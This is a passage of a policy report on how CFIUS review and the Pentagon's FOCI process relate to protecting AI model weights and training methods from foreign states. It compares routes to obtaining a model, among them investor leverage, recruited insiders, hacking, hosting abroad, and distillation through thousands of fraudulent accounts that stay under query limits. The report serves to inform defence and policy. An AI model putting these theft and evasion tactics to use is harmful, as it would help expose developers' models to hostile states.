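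The assurances can cover more risks than a CFIUS agreement. CFIUS may impose a condition only to reduce a risk that arises from the deal, while Microsoft and G42 could agree on any security measure, including protection against hackers unconnected to G42. Microsoft also needed new export licenses as it bought more chips, which gave the government repeated chances to ask for improvements, whereas an investor that has closed its deal under a CFIUS agreement may need nothing further from the government.

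The July 2026 rule removed much of that advantage. Microsoft can now send advanced chips to its Emirati data centers without a license, so Commerce can no longer set conditions for each license. The rule does not make the approvals depend on the 2024 assurances. Commerce keeps a stronger hold over G42 because of the April 2027 expiry date.

Suppose an engineer at one of the data centers copied the weights of a leading model and sold them to a Chinese laboratory. Microsoft would first have to notice the theft. If G42 was at fault, Microsoft could claim money from it in London, and Commerce could stop further chip exports to G42. Under a CFIUS agreement, the agencies could fine the companies and perhaps force an investor to sell its stake, but the laboratory would still have the weights under either arrangement.

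## How CFIUS relates to the Pentagon's foreign-ownership process

An AI company that wants classified work from the US government must pass a check on its foreign ties by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department. This check is separate from CFIUS review, which examines a transaction. DCSA examines whether the company should have a **facility clearance**, the government's determination that a company is eligible for access to classified information, and keeps checking for as long as the company holds one.

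As of 2023, DCSA also did this work for 35 other federal agencies, according to White & Case's *FOCI Update*. A company can't apply for a clearance on its own, because 32 CFR 117.9 requires a federal agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it for work that requires classified information. An AI developer that does no such work doesn't go through the process, no matter who owns it.

### What foreign ownership, control or influence means

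DCSA's test is **foreign ownership, control or influence** (FOCI). Under 32 CFR 2004.34, in the eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a US company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to "direct or decide matters" affecting its management or operations in a way that could:

- give someone unauthorized access to classified information; or
- harm the company's performance of a contract that requires such access.

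A foreign interest's power can come from shares, a contract, or influence over who sits on the board, and it counts even if never used. The Pentagon's rule, 32 CFR 117.11, contains nearly the same test.

This wording resembles CFIUS's definition of control but adds a link to classified work. DCSA considers several factors together, including any record of spying on American targets, unauthorized technology transfers or broken agreements. It also looks at how large the foreign interest is, whether a foreign government owns any of the company, what security agreements the United States has with the country involved, and how sensitive the classified information is. DCSA can also consider anything else that suggests a foreign interest could influence the company.

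| | CFIUS | FOCI process |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A deal that could give a foreign person control, or a covered investment in a TID US business | Foreign power over a company that holds or seeks a facility clearance |
| Who has duties | The investor and the American business | Mainly the American company, though the stricter agreements also bind the foreign owner |
| What it protects | National security in general | Classified information and classified contracts |
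| How long it lasts | Until CFIUS clears the deal, or until any security agreement ends | As long as the company has the clearance |
| Result of failure | Fines, a reopened review or a forced sale | Loss of the clearance |

The FOCI process covers some cases that CFIUS can't review. CFIUS can't review a new AI laboratory that a foreign state sets up in San Francisco, but the laboratory would have to resolve its FOCI before it could do classified work. The FOCI process also has no list of excepted investors, so a British fund exempt from the covered investment test can still put a company under FOCI.

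In other ways the FOCI process is much narrower than CFIUS review. If a developer trains a version of its model on classified documents, the new weights would probably be classified too, and DCSA would want to know who could access them. The weights of the ordinary commercial model normally aren't classified. If a foreign investor got a copy of them, that might concern CFIUS or the Commerce Department, but it wouldn't expose any classified information.

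### What a company must disclose

A company describes its foreign ties on Standard Form 328, the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests. It has nine questions, and a "yes" to any of them leads DCSA to assess the risk. GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026) gives February 2026 as the date of the current version. The last major revision took effect in May 2025. According to Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *DCSA Releases Updated Standard Form 328, Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests*, companies now have to report, among other things:

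- foreign owners from the same country, or from affiliated entities, who together hold more than 5 percent;
- contracts and other arrangements with foreign persons, including grants and side letters;
- foreign sources that together supply at least 15 percent of revenue or net income (the threshold used to be 30 percent);
- managers who also hold a position with a foreign person or advise one;
- foreign debts, and work such as software development that the company outsources abroad.

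An AI developer with subscribers around the world could easily pass the 15 percent mark without having any foreign shareholders, but this would not by itself mean the company is under FOCI. Thousands of small customers have no power over the company, while one foreign customer that supplies a third of its revenue might.

When the problem isn't ownership, DCSA can ask the company to change or end a contract, pay off a debt, find other sources of income, or separate the staff who do classified work. It can also ask the company to show it could survive financially without the foreign interest. This matters for AI developers that depend on large investors for their next funding round. DCSA may take those investors' informal influence into account.

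### The FOCI instruments

When foreigners own part of a company, DCSA chooses from a standard set of instruments based mostly on whether the foreign owner has a right to board representation and whether it effectively controls the company.

| Instrument | When DCSA uses it | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign owner can't elect a director and has no other right to board representation | The board certifies that the owner will have no access to classified information |
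| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to board representation but not effective control | At least one outside director with a clearance |
| Special security agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | The owner keeps a minority of the board seats |
| Proxy agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | Cleared Americans exercise the owner's votes |
| Voting trust | The owner effectively controls the company | Cleared Americans hold legal title to the shares and vote them |

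In a **board resolution**, the directors name the foreign shareholder, describe its shares, and promise to keep the shareholder away from classified information and from positions where it could influence classified work. They must confirm every year that the resolution still works. By 2023, DCSA was increasingly using a "special" board resolution for minority stakes, according to White & Case. The special version adds conditions for other foreign ties, such as a requirement to tell government customers about a foreign supplier.

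A **security control agreement** requires the board to include at least one outside director, who must be a US citizen with a security clearance and no earlier connection to the company or the foreign owner. It does not limit the kinds of classified information the company may handle.

A **special security agreement** lets a foreign owner take part in running the business. According to Steptoe's account from about 2015, the company typically needed at least three outside directors, who had to outnumber the other directors. The owner can argue for a new product or a bigger budget, but it can't outvote the outside directors.

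Under a **proxy agreement** or a **voting trust**, the owner gives up much more control. It still receives the profits, and the agreement may let it approve a few major decisions, such as a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of most of the company's assets. American proxy holders or trustees make the other decisions. The company must also be able to operate independently of its owner. A foreign technology group that bought an AI developer to combine their research teams would probably find either arrangement close to useless.

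All the instruments except a board resolution require a government security committee, a permanent board committee that oversees classified work. DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year, and the committee's chairman must report every violation annually, including accidental ones. The company also writes a technology control plan for keeping foreign employees and visitors away from information they are not allowed to see. DCSA may require further plans for separating computer networks or for services that the company and its owner provide to each other.

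DCSA can also grant a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract when a company can't or won't accept any of these instruments, but only in exceptional circumstances.

#### The national interest determination

A company under a special security agreement usually needs another approval before it can see **proscribed information**, the rules' term for the most sensitive material. This includes Top Secret information, special access programs (secret projects with extra restrictions), certain intelligence, secure communications material and nuclear weapons data. To approve access, DCSA must make a **national interest determination**, a finding that the access is consistent with US national security interests.

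For three of the categories, DCSA also needs approval from the agency that controls the information: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence, the National Security Agency for secure communications, and the Energy Department for nuclear data. Each agency has 30 days to approve, refuse or ask for more information. If the Energy Department refuses but the National Security Agency approves, the company can work with the secure communications material but not the nuclear data.

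A proxy agreement or voting trust doesn't require this determination, because the foreign owner no longer directs the business. A foreign buyer may therefore have to choose between keeping a say in how the company is run and letting it compete freely for the most highly classified contracts.

### When a cleared company takes foreign money

A deal between a foreign investor and a cleared company can go through both processes at once. They are legally separate and run on different schedules.

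Under 32 CFR 117.8, the company must report to DCSA in writing when it enters discussions that may reasonably lead to effective foreign ownership or control. Once it starts negotiating a merger, acquisition or takeover, it must identify the possible investor, propose a way to deal with the FOCI, and hand over the purchase and shareholder agreements. A small minority investment may not trigger these advance duties, but the company must still update its Form 328 if the investment materially changes its earlier answers.

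In White & Case's experience, FOCI cases generally took more than a year in 2023, while a single CFIUS filing can take at most 120 days by law. DCSA promises in its *Mitigation Process* to tell a company, within 30 days of receiving all the documents, whether it needs FOCI measures, but negotiating and approving the measures takes much longer. CFIUS tells parties they may wish to start or even finish parallel processes such as the FOCI process before filing a notice.

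The Defense Department votes in CFIUS, and its agency DCSA runs the FOCI review. If DCSA and the company can't agree on the main terms of a FOCI plan, or the company hasn't met its reporting duties, DCSA may recommend that CFIUS open a full investigation. Steptoe warned that DCSA's dissatisfaction could strengthen the position of CFIUS members who already disliked a deal, while a good report from DCSA could help the buyer. A foreign investor that treats the company's security clearance as a formality may therefore put the whole purchase at risk.

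#### If the deal closes first

Companies have often closed a deal before the final FOCI agreement was ready, which they could do by signing a commitment letter that accepted the main terms and some temporary security measures. In 2013 the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, told companies that closing without an approved letter "will result in the invalidation" of the clearance.

The current rule is more flexible and lets DCSA leave an existing clearance in force while the company negotiates security measures in good faith, if nothing indicates that classified information is at risk. DCSA can also invalidate the clearance until the measures are in place. It must invalidate the clearance if the company cannot or will not agree on suitable measures, and must revoke it if no measures could remove the danger.

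A company with an invalidated clearance can't bid on or receive new classified contracts, though it may continue existing work if the government customer agrees. A company whose clearance is revoked must return its classified material or dispose of it as DCSA instructs. A company still applying for its first clearance can't get access to classified information until it has dealt with the FOCI.

A cleared AI developer might sell 30 percent of its shares and two board seats to a foreign technology group, closing the deal in March while DCSA is still negotiating. The developer might then keep running its model for an intelligence agency through the summer but miss a June competition for a new classified contract. DCSA has power over the developer's clearance, but undoing the sale would be up to CFIUS or the President.

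### Tools the two processes share

CFIUS can often leave classified information to the Pentagon's FOCI rules, but it uses similar tools to protect unclassified technology. The security directors in its agreements resemble the outside directors used under FOCI, and it can also use proxy holders, separate networks and visit controls. According to Torres Trade Law, the agencies that monitor CFIUS agreements expect companies to have detailed procedures, such as a technology control plan.

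Steptoe described draft CFIUS agreements as a mix of provisions from several agencies, which the parties could then negotiate. FOCI agreements, by contrast, followed templates that left little room to change the substance. DCSA has since become more willing to adapt the agreements to a particular company's risks, so the difference is probably smaller now.

Companies often put their classified contracts in a separate subsidiary so the foreign owner can run the rest of the business normally. CFIUS may see this subsidiary, with its approved directors and protected network, as a convenient place to also put sensitive unclassified products. Steptoe advised buyers to explain early why moving those products would be commercially unworkable.

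This could be a serious problem for an AI developer. A manufacturer might be able to move one sensitive product line to a subsidiary and keep selling everything else. But if a developer's many services all run on one model, moving the model's weights to the subsidiary would put most of its business there.

### The 4 percent stake under both processes

In the earlier example, a fund wholly owned by a foreign state pays $2 billion for 4 percent of an AI developer. In this version, the developer has a facility clearance.

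| Version | CFIUS | FOCI process |
|---|---|---|
| A: no special rights | Not reviewable | Below the 5 percent ownership threshold on its own; probably a board resolution at most |
| B: observer seat | Reviewable if the developer is a TID US business | The developer should disclose the seat; probably a board resolution with extra conditions |
| C: access to training methods | Reviewable if the developer is a TID US business and the methods are necessary to develop or produce a critical technology | The developer must disclose the arrangement; DCSA would look for any risk to classified work |

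In version A, if a second fund from the same country owns 2 percent of the developer, the two stakes add up to 6 percent. The developer has to report them even if both funds are passive and CFIUS has no power to review either one.

White & Case reports that DCSA expects companies to disclose a foreign investor's right to a board observer seat. The rules reserve a security control agreement for an investor with a right to "representation" on the board, but they don't specify whether a nonvoting observer counts. A special board resolution seems more natural for an observer. If the fund got a full seat instead, the developer would probably need a security control agreement and an outside director.

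The two processes differ most in version C. If the developer did its classified work in a separate building on a separate network, DCSA might be satisfied even though the fund could read about the commercial model's training methods. CFIUS could object to that access. If the developer had no clearance, the FOCI column of the table would be empty in all three versions.

FOCI disclosures could still help CFIUS. An observer seat that the parties never mentioned to CFIUS might appear on the developer's Form 328, where Defense Department officials would see it. Those officials could then refer the deal to CFIUS as a non-notified transaction.

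### Extending the process to unclassified contracts

Companies can do sensitive work for the Pentagon without seeing classified information, so section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020 requires many contractors and subcontractors to disclose their ownership and any FOCI. A 2021 law added a deadline for changing the contracting rules. The Pentagon originally planned to finish the rule in 2021, according to King & Spalding's *The FOCI Requirements Are Coming to Unclassified Defense Contracts*. It issued internal procedures in May 2024 and proposed the rule on May 7, 2026.

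The proposal in the Federal Register would apply to contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million. A company would have to submit Form 328 through DCSA's online system and get an "eligible" status there before the Pentagon could award it a contract or modify or extend an existing one. If officials found a risk that the company could reduce, the company would have to agree to their measures at the time of the award and carry them out within 90 days.

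The duties would continue during the contract. If a company concluded that an ownership change might place it under FOCI, it would have three business days to report the details. If DCSA told the company that its ownership posed a risk, the company would have ten business days to start a plan. It would also have to make sure its larger subcontractors stayed eligible.

For companies without a clearance, the proposed test would cover foreign power that might endanger national security or compromise "sensitive data, systems, or processes". The proposal doesn't define these terms, which could cover much more than the classified information at the center of the existing test.

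#### How many companies it would affect

The Pentagon estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, 57 percent of them small. Officials started with the 3,774 companies that won awards above $5 million in an average year from fiscal 2022 to 2024, excluding purely commercial awards. They then assumed two bidders for each award and five subcontractors for each winner.

The official number seems to come from multiplying 3,774 by two and then by five. This calculation counts five subcontractors for each losing bidder and leaves out the bidders themselves. Adding the assumed 7,548 bidders to the winners' 18,870 subcontractors would give 26,418. The official number is therefore better read as a rough guess at how many companies the rule might affect than as a count of contractors.

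#### Commercial products and services

The rule would generally exempt commercial products and services, roughly those that a company also sells to the public. A senior Pentagon official could remove the exemption for a contract that posed a risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes. The Pentagon hadn't chosen this official when it published the proposal. The estimate of 37,740 assumes no purely commercial contracts would lose the exemption. Covington expects the rule could affect many commercial technology companies that handle sensitive unclassified information for the Pentagon.

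#### Industry objections

CODSIA (2026), a council of eight industry associations that includes software and technology groups, supports the rule's aim but objects to much of its design. Its main complaint is that a slow DCSA review could delay a contract even if nobody had found a problem with the company. It wants the Pentagon to allow contract awards when a company has filed everything on time and DCSA hasn't identified a risk that the company can't reduce.

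CODSIA also wants a definition of sensitive data and clearer guidance for venture-backed companies, including on how to treat board observers. It argues that three days is too short to investigate an ownership change and ten days too short to plan new governance arrangements with investors. Listed companies have the added difficulty that their shareholders change daily.

The worry about delays is well founded. DCSA carries out less than 40 percent of its required inspections of contractor facilities and has a small workforce and an inadequate computer system, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). GAO also found that DCSA made just over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025 with about 470 industrial security staff. Assessing a form takes less work than inspecting a facility, so these figures don't prove that DCSA would fall behind. DCSA has said it is ready for the new filings and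 has a plan to handle them on time, according to Crowell's *Proposed DFARS Rule Could Require Disclosures and Mitigation*. The 2024 procedures give it 25 business days for each assessment, but the proposed contract rule doesn't include that deadline or explain what happens if DCSA misses it.

#### Where the proposal stands

The comment period closed on July 6, 2026, with 36 comments. Covington had expected a final rule later in the year. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the next defense authorization bill that would lower the threshold from $5 million to $500,000. According to Covington, the bill was awaiting action by the full Senate in July.

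### What the rule would mean for an AI company

The effect on an AI company would depend on what it sold. If the Pentagon bought $40 million of ordinary chatbot subscriptions, the commercial exemption would probably apply unless the senior official removed it. If it paid the same company the same amount for a custom planning tool built from sensitive supply data, the company would probably have to file Form 328, even without any classified work. A developer that built a custom model for a larger defense contractor could also be covered if its subcontract exceeded $5 million.

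The company would then have to describe its foreign investors' board rights, side letters and other ties. A developer that raised money twice a year might have to file again for each round during the contract. In version B, the fund's observer seat would bring it to DCSA's attention. In version C, officials would have to decide whether the developer's training methods were "sensitive processes". If they were, the FOCI process could protect unclassified AI technology from an investor.

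The government's leverage over the company would still come from the contract. A developer choosing between $2 billion from a foreign fund and a $10 million Pentagon contract could keep the investor and give up the contract. Giving up the contract wouldn't let it avoid CFIUS, because CFIUS's authority over a deal doesn't depend on whether the company sells to the government.

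## What investment screening can and cannot secure for model weights

CFIUS has power only over investments, so it can do little to stop a foreign state from getting an American AI model in other ways. The state could recruit an engineer, break into a server, or send the model millions of questions and train another model on the answers.

American intelligence agencies judge that foreign governments are "extremely likely" to use a range of methods to obtain critical American technologies, according to CFIUS's annual report for 2025. The report names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats, but adds that countries with closer ties to the United States have also spied to get American technology. A friendly country of origin therefore offers only limited reassurance about an investor.

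The agencies made this judgment about critical technologies in general, not about AI models. CFIUS must also tell Congress whether any country has a coordinated strategy for buying American companies with critical technologies, but for 2025 it said it couldn't give a meaningful unclassified summary of its answer. Its analysts studied only mergers and acquisitions, not licensing, contracts or other arrangements. The public therefore can't compare how much technology leaves through investments with how much leaves in other ways.

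### RAND's list of attacks

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a widely used account of how someone might steal a model, draws on interviews with 32 experts, including staff of AI companies and national security officials. It lists 38 methods of attack, ranging from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, identifies 38 attack vectors, one of which is close to what CFIUS worries about. In an "organizational leverage attack", someone gains financial or legal power over a company, for example through investments or grants that look innocent, and uses it to get access. The company may not realize what has happened. For instance, an investor could encourage a developer to work with another institution and use its software, which would give that institution legitimate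 access.

RAND estimated how feasible each method was for different attackers, not how much each adds to the total risk, so its list can't be used to conclude that investment accounts for one thirty-eighth of the danger. Still, a state could use most of the listed methods without ever buying a share.

### Nine routes compared

RAND concentrated on theft, but a foreign state could also get a model with the developer's consent. The table groups the lawful and unlawful routes into nine categories. The third column shows what a security agreement could do about each if the developer already had a foreign investor whose deal CFIUS could review.

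| Route | Is there a deal CFIUS can review? | Could an agreement close the route? | Other law or protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights that come with a stake | Yes, if the stake gives control or is a covered investment | Mostly, by removing or limiting the rights | Export controls, if they cover the technology |
| Pressure through a board or funder | Often for a board seat, rarely for informal pressure | Partly | FOCI rules, if the company has a facility clearance |
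| Lawful transfer to a partner | Usually not | Yes, by banning the transfer | Export limits on certain countries, users and uses |
| Hosting abroad | No | Yes, by keeping the weights in the United States | Chip export controls and private contracts |
| Commercial contract without equity | No | Partly, by requiring approval of vendors and contracts | Export controls; Justice Department rules on sensitive data |
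| Recruited insider | No | Partly | Trade secret and espionage law |
| Network intrusion | No | Partly | Computer crime law |
| Distillation | No | Hardly at all | The developer's terms of service |
| Open publication | No | Only if the risk of publication arises from the deal | Usually none |

Only the first two routes normally begin with a transaction CFIUS can review. For the others, an agreement helps only if the developer has the right kind of foreign investor, and only to the extent that the investor's deal creates or increases the risk.

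### Pressure, partners and contracts

A funder can pressure a developer without owning any of it. Suppose a state-owned bank lends a developer $3 billion for a data center, then hints that it will renew the loan only if the developer installs its best model on the bank's own servers. CFIUS can't review an ordinary loan. If the developer had a facility clearance, DCSA could treat the debt as a source of foreign influence, but its main concern would be classified work.

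Developers sometimes transfer weights lawfully by letting a customer run a model on the customer's own machines, which RAND treats as one of five settings in which weights need protection. The customer gets the whole model, so the safety of the weights depends on the customer's security. CFIUS has no role unless the customer also acquires a stake in the developer. Since November 2026, the developer generally hasn't needed an export license either, unless the rules restrict the particular country, customer or use.

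This may be the widest gap in the table, because a complete copy can leave the country without needing any agency's approval. The main safeguard is the developer's commercial interest in not giving a model it spent billions of dollars on to someone who might copy it. That interest is weaker if the developer is short of cash or the model is a year old, though an older model might still be useful to a foreign military.

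Other contracts give a foreign company access to a building or network rather than to the model itself. RAND describes how thieves entered the retailer Target's network through its heating and cooling system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) warns data center developers that foreign risk can come from suppliers, vendor connections and customers as well as investors. It recommends finding out who designs, updates and services the power, cooling and control systems.

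CFIUS can't review a standalone maintenance contract, but if it has jurisdiction over an investment in the same company, it can set conditions on the company's vendors and outside contracts. Some of its measures in 2025 allowed only authorized vendors to supply certain products, or required companies to review outside contracts before giving anyone access to systems or data. The Justice Department's Data Security Program can also restrict vendor, employment and investment arrangements, but it covers sensitive personal and government data, not model weights.

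**Hosting abroad** raises a similar problem even if the developer keeps the passwords. A CFIUS agreement could require a developer to keep its weights in the United States, but the developer would then have to serve its overseas customers from American data centers. Without such an agreement, protection depends largely on the conditions attached to chip exports and on contracts like the Microsoft–G42 assurances. WilmerHale advises companies to examine the host country's laws and stability, and notes that drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026. Weights could become much harder to guard if an attack forced staff to leave.

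### Insiders and hackers

Most employees of an AI developer have no connection with its investors. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On the government's account, the engineer got the secrets through a job, not an investment, so investment screening would not have applied.

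A recruiter working for a foreign government can hide this from the AI company employees they approach. RAND points out that if an employee thinks the company is too secretive, the recruiter can pretend to be campaigning for openness. If the employee thinks AI is moving too fast, the recruiter can invent a plan to slow it down. A CFIUS agreement could limit the damage by requiring two people to approve every copy of the weights, but it can't do much about what employees believe. AI companies have started to hire from American intelligence agencies to deal with state espionage (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

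RAND also defined five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger attack than the one below it. A later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, repeats the estimates of what each attack might involve:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
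| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with good access |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

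The most capable countries can carry out more than 100 level 4 operations a year.

Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below RAND's security level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The sources are anonymous, and RAND intended its levels as rough benchmarks, not pass-or-fail standards. But if the report is right, a capable state could probably steal the weights of either company's best model with a standard operation.

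In the running example, a foreign fund pays $2 billion for 4 percent of a developer. A level 4 operation costs up to $10 million, or one two-hundredth as much, on top of the hackers' existing equipment and access. The fund can sell its shares later, so the $2 billion isn't simply an expense, but a state that wanted only the weights would still have little reason to buy the stake.

Several groups have tried to make Security Level 5, the highest level, achievable. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach it. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including AI company decision-makers, data center operators and chip suppliers. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first revision of a standard for AI data centers, but companies still have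 to implement it.

### Training methods are harder to guard

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes of storage, which helps defenders because that much data takes time to copy. One of RAND's level 4 measures is hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system holding the weights. If the limit were one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, and defenders might notice the transfer before it finished.

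Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's approach to training methods, which they call algorithmic insights, and counted 44 ways to obtain them. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal something in conversation or at a conference. This is expert opinion rather than a count of actual leaks, but it makes sense because a training method can be short enough to explain over dinner.

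Methods can also be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to the same study. A thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen method, whereas stolen weights are ready to run.

Investment screening may therefore protect training methods more than weights. Investors don't usually need a copy of the weights, and a developer can refuse to provide one without offending them. But board members and technical partners often hear about plans, experiments and failures. Limiting how fast data can leave the company's servers doesn't prevent an investor from learning about these in a board meeting, but CFIUS can sometimes remove the investor's right to attend. However, the covered investment test can leave out access to training methods when they aren't needed to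 produce a critical technology.

### Distillation

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) since 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew. CyberScoop reported that the agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' AI strategy.

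American developers had made similar accusations earlier in the year. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might reach in a few months. RAND recommends limiting how many questions one account can ask, but a company with 24,000 accounts can stay under a fairly strict limit.

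CFIUS can't do much to stop companies from training their own models on the answers a developer's model gives, because paying for a subscription isn't an investment. A security agreement could forbid a particular investor to do this, but it wouldn't bind non-investors such as DeepSeek. Better protection for the weights wouldn't solve the problem either, because customers could copy some of the model's abilities from its answers even if the weights were kept in a security level 5 data center.

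The remaining defenses are checking customers' identities, looking for suspicious patterns and closing accounts. The campaigns also broke the American companies' terms of service, according to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*, but suing would be difficult if the customer used a false name and had no property in the United States.

It is less clear how much a foreign state gains from distillation. The agencies' figures measure how much text the companies collected, not how much that text improved their models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting and stopping distillation, Axios reported. A distilled model also isn't an exact copy, since the company that trains it never sees the original weights.

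### Published and leaked weights

Investment screening cannot protect weights that anyone can download. CFIUS could bar a developer from publishing future weights if, for example, a foreign investor had gained the power to force their release. But if the developer had always planned to release the model, it would be hard to argue that the risk arose from the investment.

A leak has the same result without the developer's consent. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

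### What outbound rules add

Since January 2, 2025, Treasury rules separate from CFIUS review have covered some American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, semiconductors or quantum technology. The rules prohibit some deals and require investors to notify the Treasury of others. They carry out a 2023 executive order concerned with both the money and the "intangible benefits" that American investment can bring, such as an experienced investor's help in hiring managers and finding customers.

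The Treasury Department received about 100 notifications under its outbound investment program in roughly 21 months. Congress wrote the program into law in December 2025, and on October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed new rules that would prohibit American investment in any AI system developed by a covered Chinese company, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*. The current rules are based on a model's intended use and the computing power used to train it, but the Treasury concluded that AI was changing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models.

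The proposal would also cover more companies that have moved abroad. Rhodium Group gives the example of Manus, a Chinese AI startup that moved to Singapore. The Treasury had struggled to justify reviewing the American venture firm Benchmark's investment in Manus. Under the proposal, a company could be covered if a Chinese person can direct its management or if its main business activities are in China, wherever its formal headquarters are. Comments are due by December 7, 2026, and the law requires a final rule by March 13, 2027.

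The outbound investment rules cover one gap in CFIUS's authority, though they don't secure an American developer's weights. Suppose an American venture capitalist sits on the board of a leading American developer and wants to invest in a Chinese competitor and advise it. CFIUS can't review the American stake, because the investor isn't a foreign person. The outbound rules could block the Chinese investment, which would give the investor less reason to share what they heard at the American company.

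### The argument for screening

The main argument for using investment screening to protect AI companies is that it can stop access that technical defenses would allow. Suppose a contract lets an investor's engineers inspect a developer's training system four times a year. They have valid badges and passwords, so the security system lets them in, as designed. Ending this access requires changing the contract, and the developer may not want to upset an investor it needs.

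CFIUS also acts when a company has a strong reason to cooperate. A developer that needs $10 billion by March might accept a security officer, outside audits and a separate network, even if it would fight a general law requiring the same things. If CFIUS sets these conditions before the deal closes, it doesn't have to recover information the investor has already seen.

Some of the benefit of screening may never appear in CFIUS's statistics. A developer that wants to avoid a review can sell shares without board seats or technical access, and lawyers may recommend this before anyone contacts the government. Screening can therefore have an effect even when there are few AI cases, but that effect is very hard to measure because these decisions go unrecorded.

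Investment screening can protect model weights only if four conditions hold. These conditions are easier to test on version B of the running example, in which the foreign fund gets an observer seat.

**CFIUS must be able to review the deal.** It probably can if the developer runs a popular chatbot, but perhaps not if the developer sells an equally powerful model only to businesses.

**The risk must arise from the deal.** Once CFIUS has jurisdiction, it considers all the relevant national security risks, so it can examine risks to the model weights even if it has jurisdiction only because the company handles personal data. But it would have trouble requiring level 5 security for the whole company if the deal only lets the investor send one person to board meetings.

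Officials must be able to check compliance with the terms of a national security agreement. They can read the observer's papers and look for an account in the observer's name, but they can't monitor everything the observer says after returning home.

**Agreements need continued checking.** A developer that released a new model every four months would release about 18 models in the roughly six years between typical site visits. An agreement that named a particular model or server could become outdated long before anyone formally ended it.

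An investor's rights can meet all four conditions, in which case screening may be the best tool available. Hacking by an unrelated government usually does not meet the second condition.

### Companies with no foreign investors

Opponents of relying on screening can point out that it does not cover companies with only American investors. For example, two developers might have equally capable models and equally weak security. One takes money from a Gulf fund under a CFIUS agreement that requires it to separate its networks and submit to audits. The other raises the same amount from American pension funds and has no such duties. A hacking group that wants a model can attack the second developer instead.

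It makes little sense for the protection of a dangerous technology to depend on who owns shares in its developer. A company with only American investors may be even more exposed if a national security agreement makes its foreign-funded competitor harder to attack. Screening could also give officials false confidence if they treat a lack of foreign investors as evidence that a company is safe.

The reported security level of OpenAI and Anthropic gives this objection some support. Both companies have taken money from Gulf state funds, yet reportedly neither is ready for a determined attack by a leading state. Accepting foreign money, with whatever review followed, hasn't been enough to bring either company up to level 4. This doesn't show that CFIUS agreements fail, because it isn't publicly known whether either company has one.

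Supporters of screening can reply that CFIUS was not designed to protect model weights by itself, and that blocking one route to them is useful even if others remain open. Section 721 limits CFIUS to acting where other laws are inadequate, and RAND warns that strong protection against one type of attack doesn't protect a company from the rest.

It is fair to defend screening as covering only one route to model weights, but that defense depends on other measures covering the rest. Laws against hacking and trade secret theft punish people after the fact, if the government can find and arrest them, and don't require developers to reach any particular level of security. Export controls could restrict some otherwise lawful transfers, but the Commerce Department no longer lists model weights as a controlled item.

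Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a business decision. A security requirement that covered every leading developer would remove the difference between the two companies in the example, but it would be very burdensome at the higher security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting training methods from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, government-style background checks and limits on researchers' travel, and that companies might need the government's help with some of these measures.

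A security requirement for developers wouldn't replace CFIUS review, because a developer could pass every security test and still sell an investor the right to attend its research meetings.
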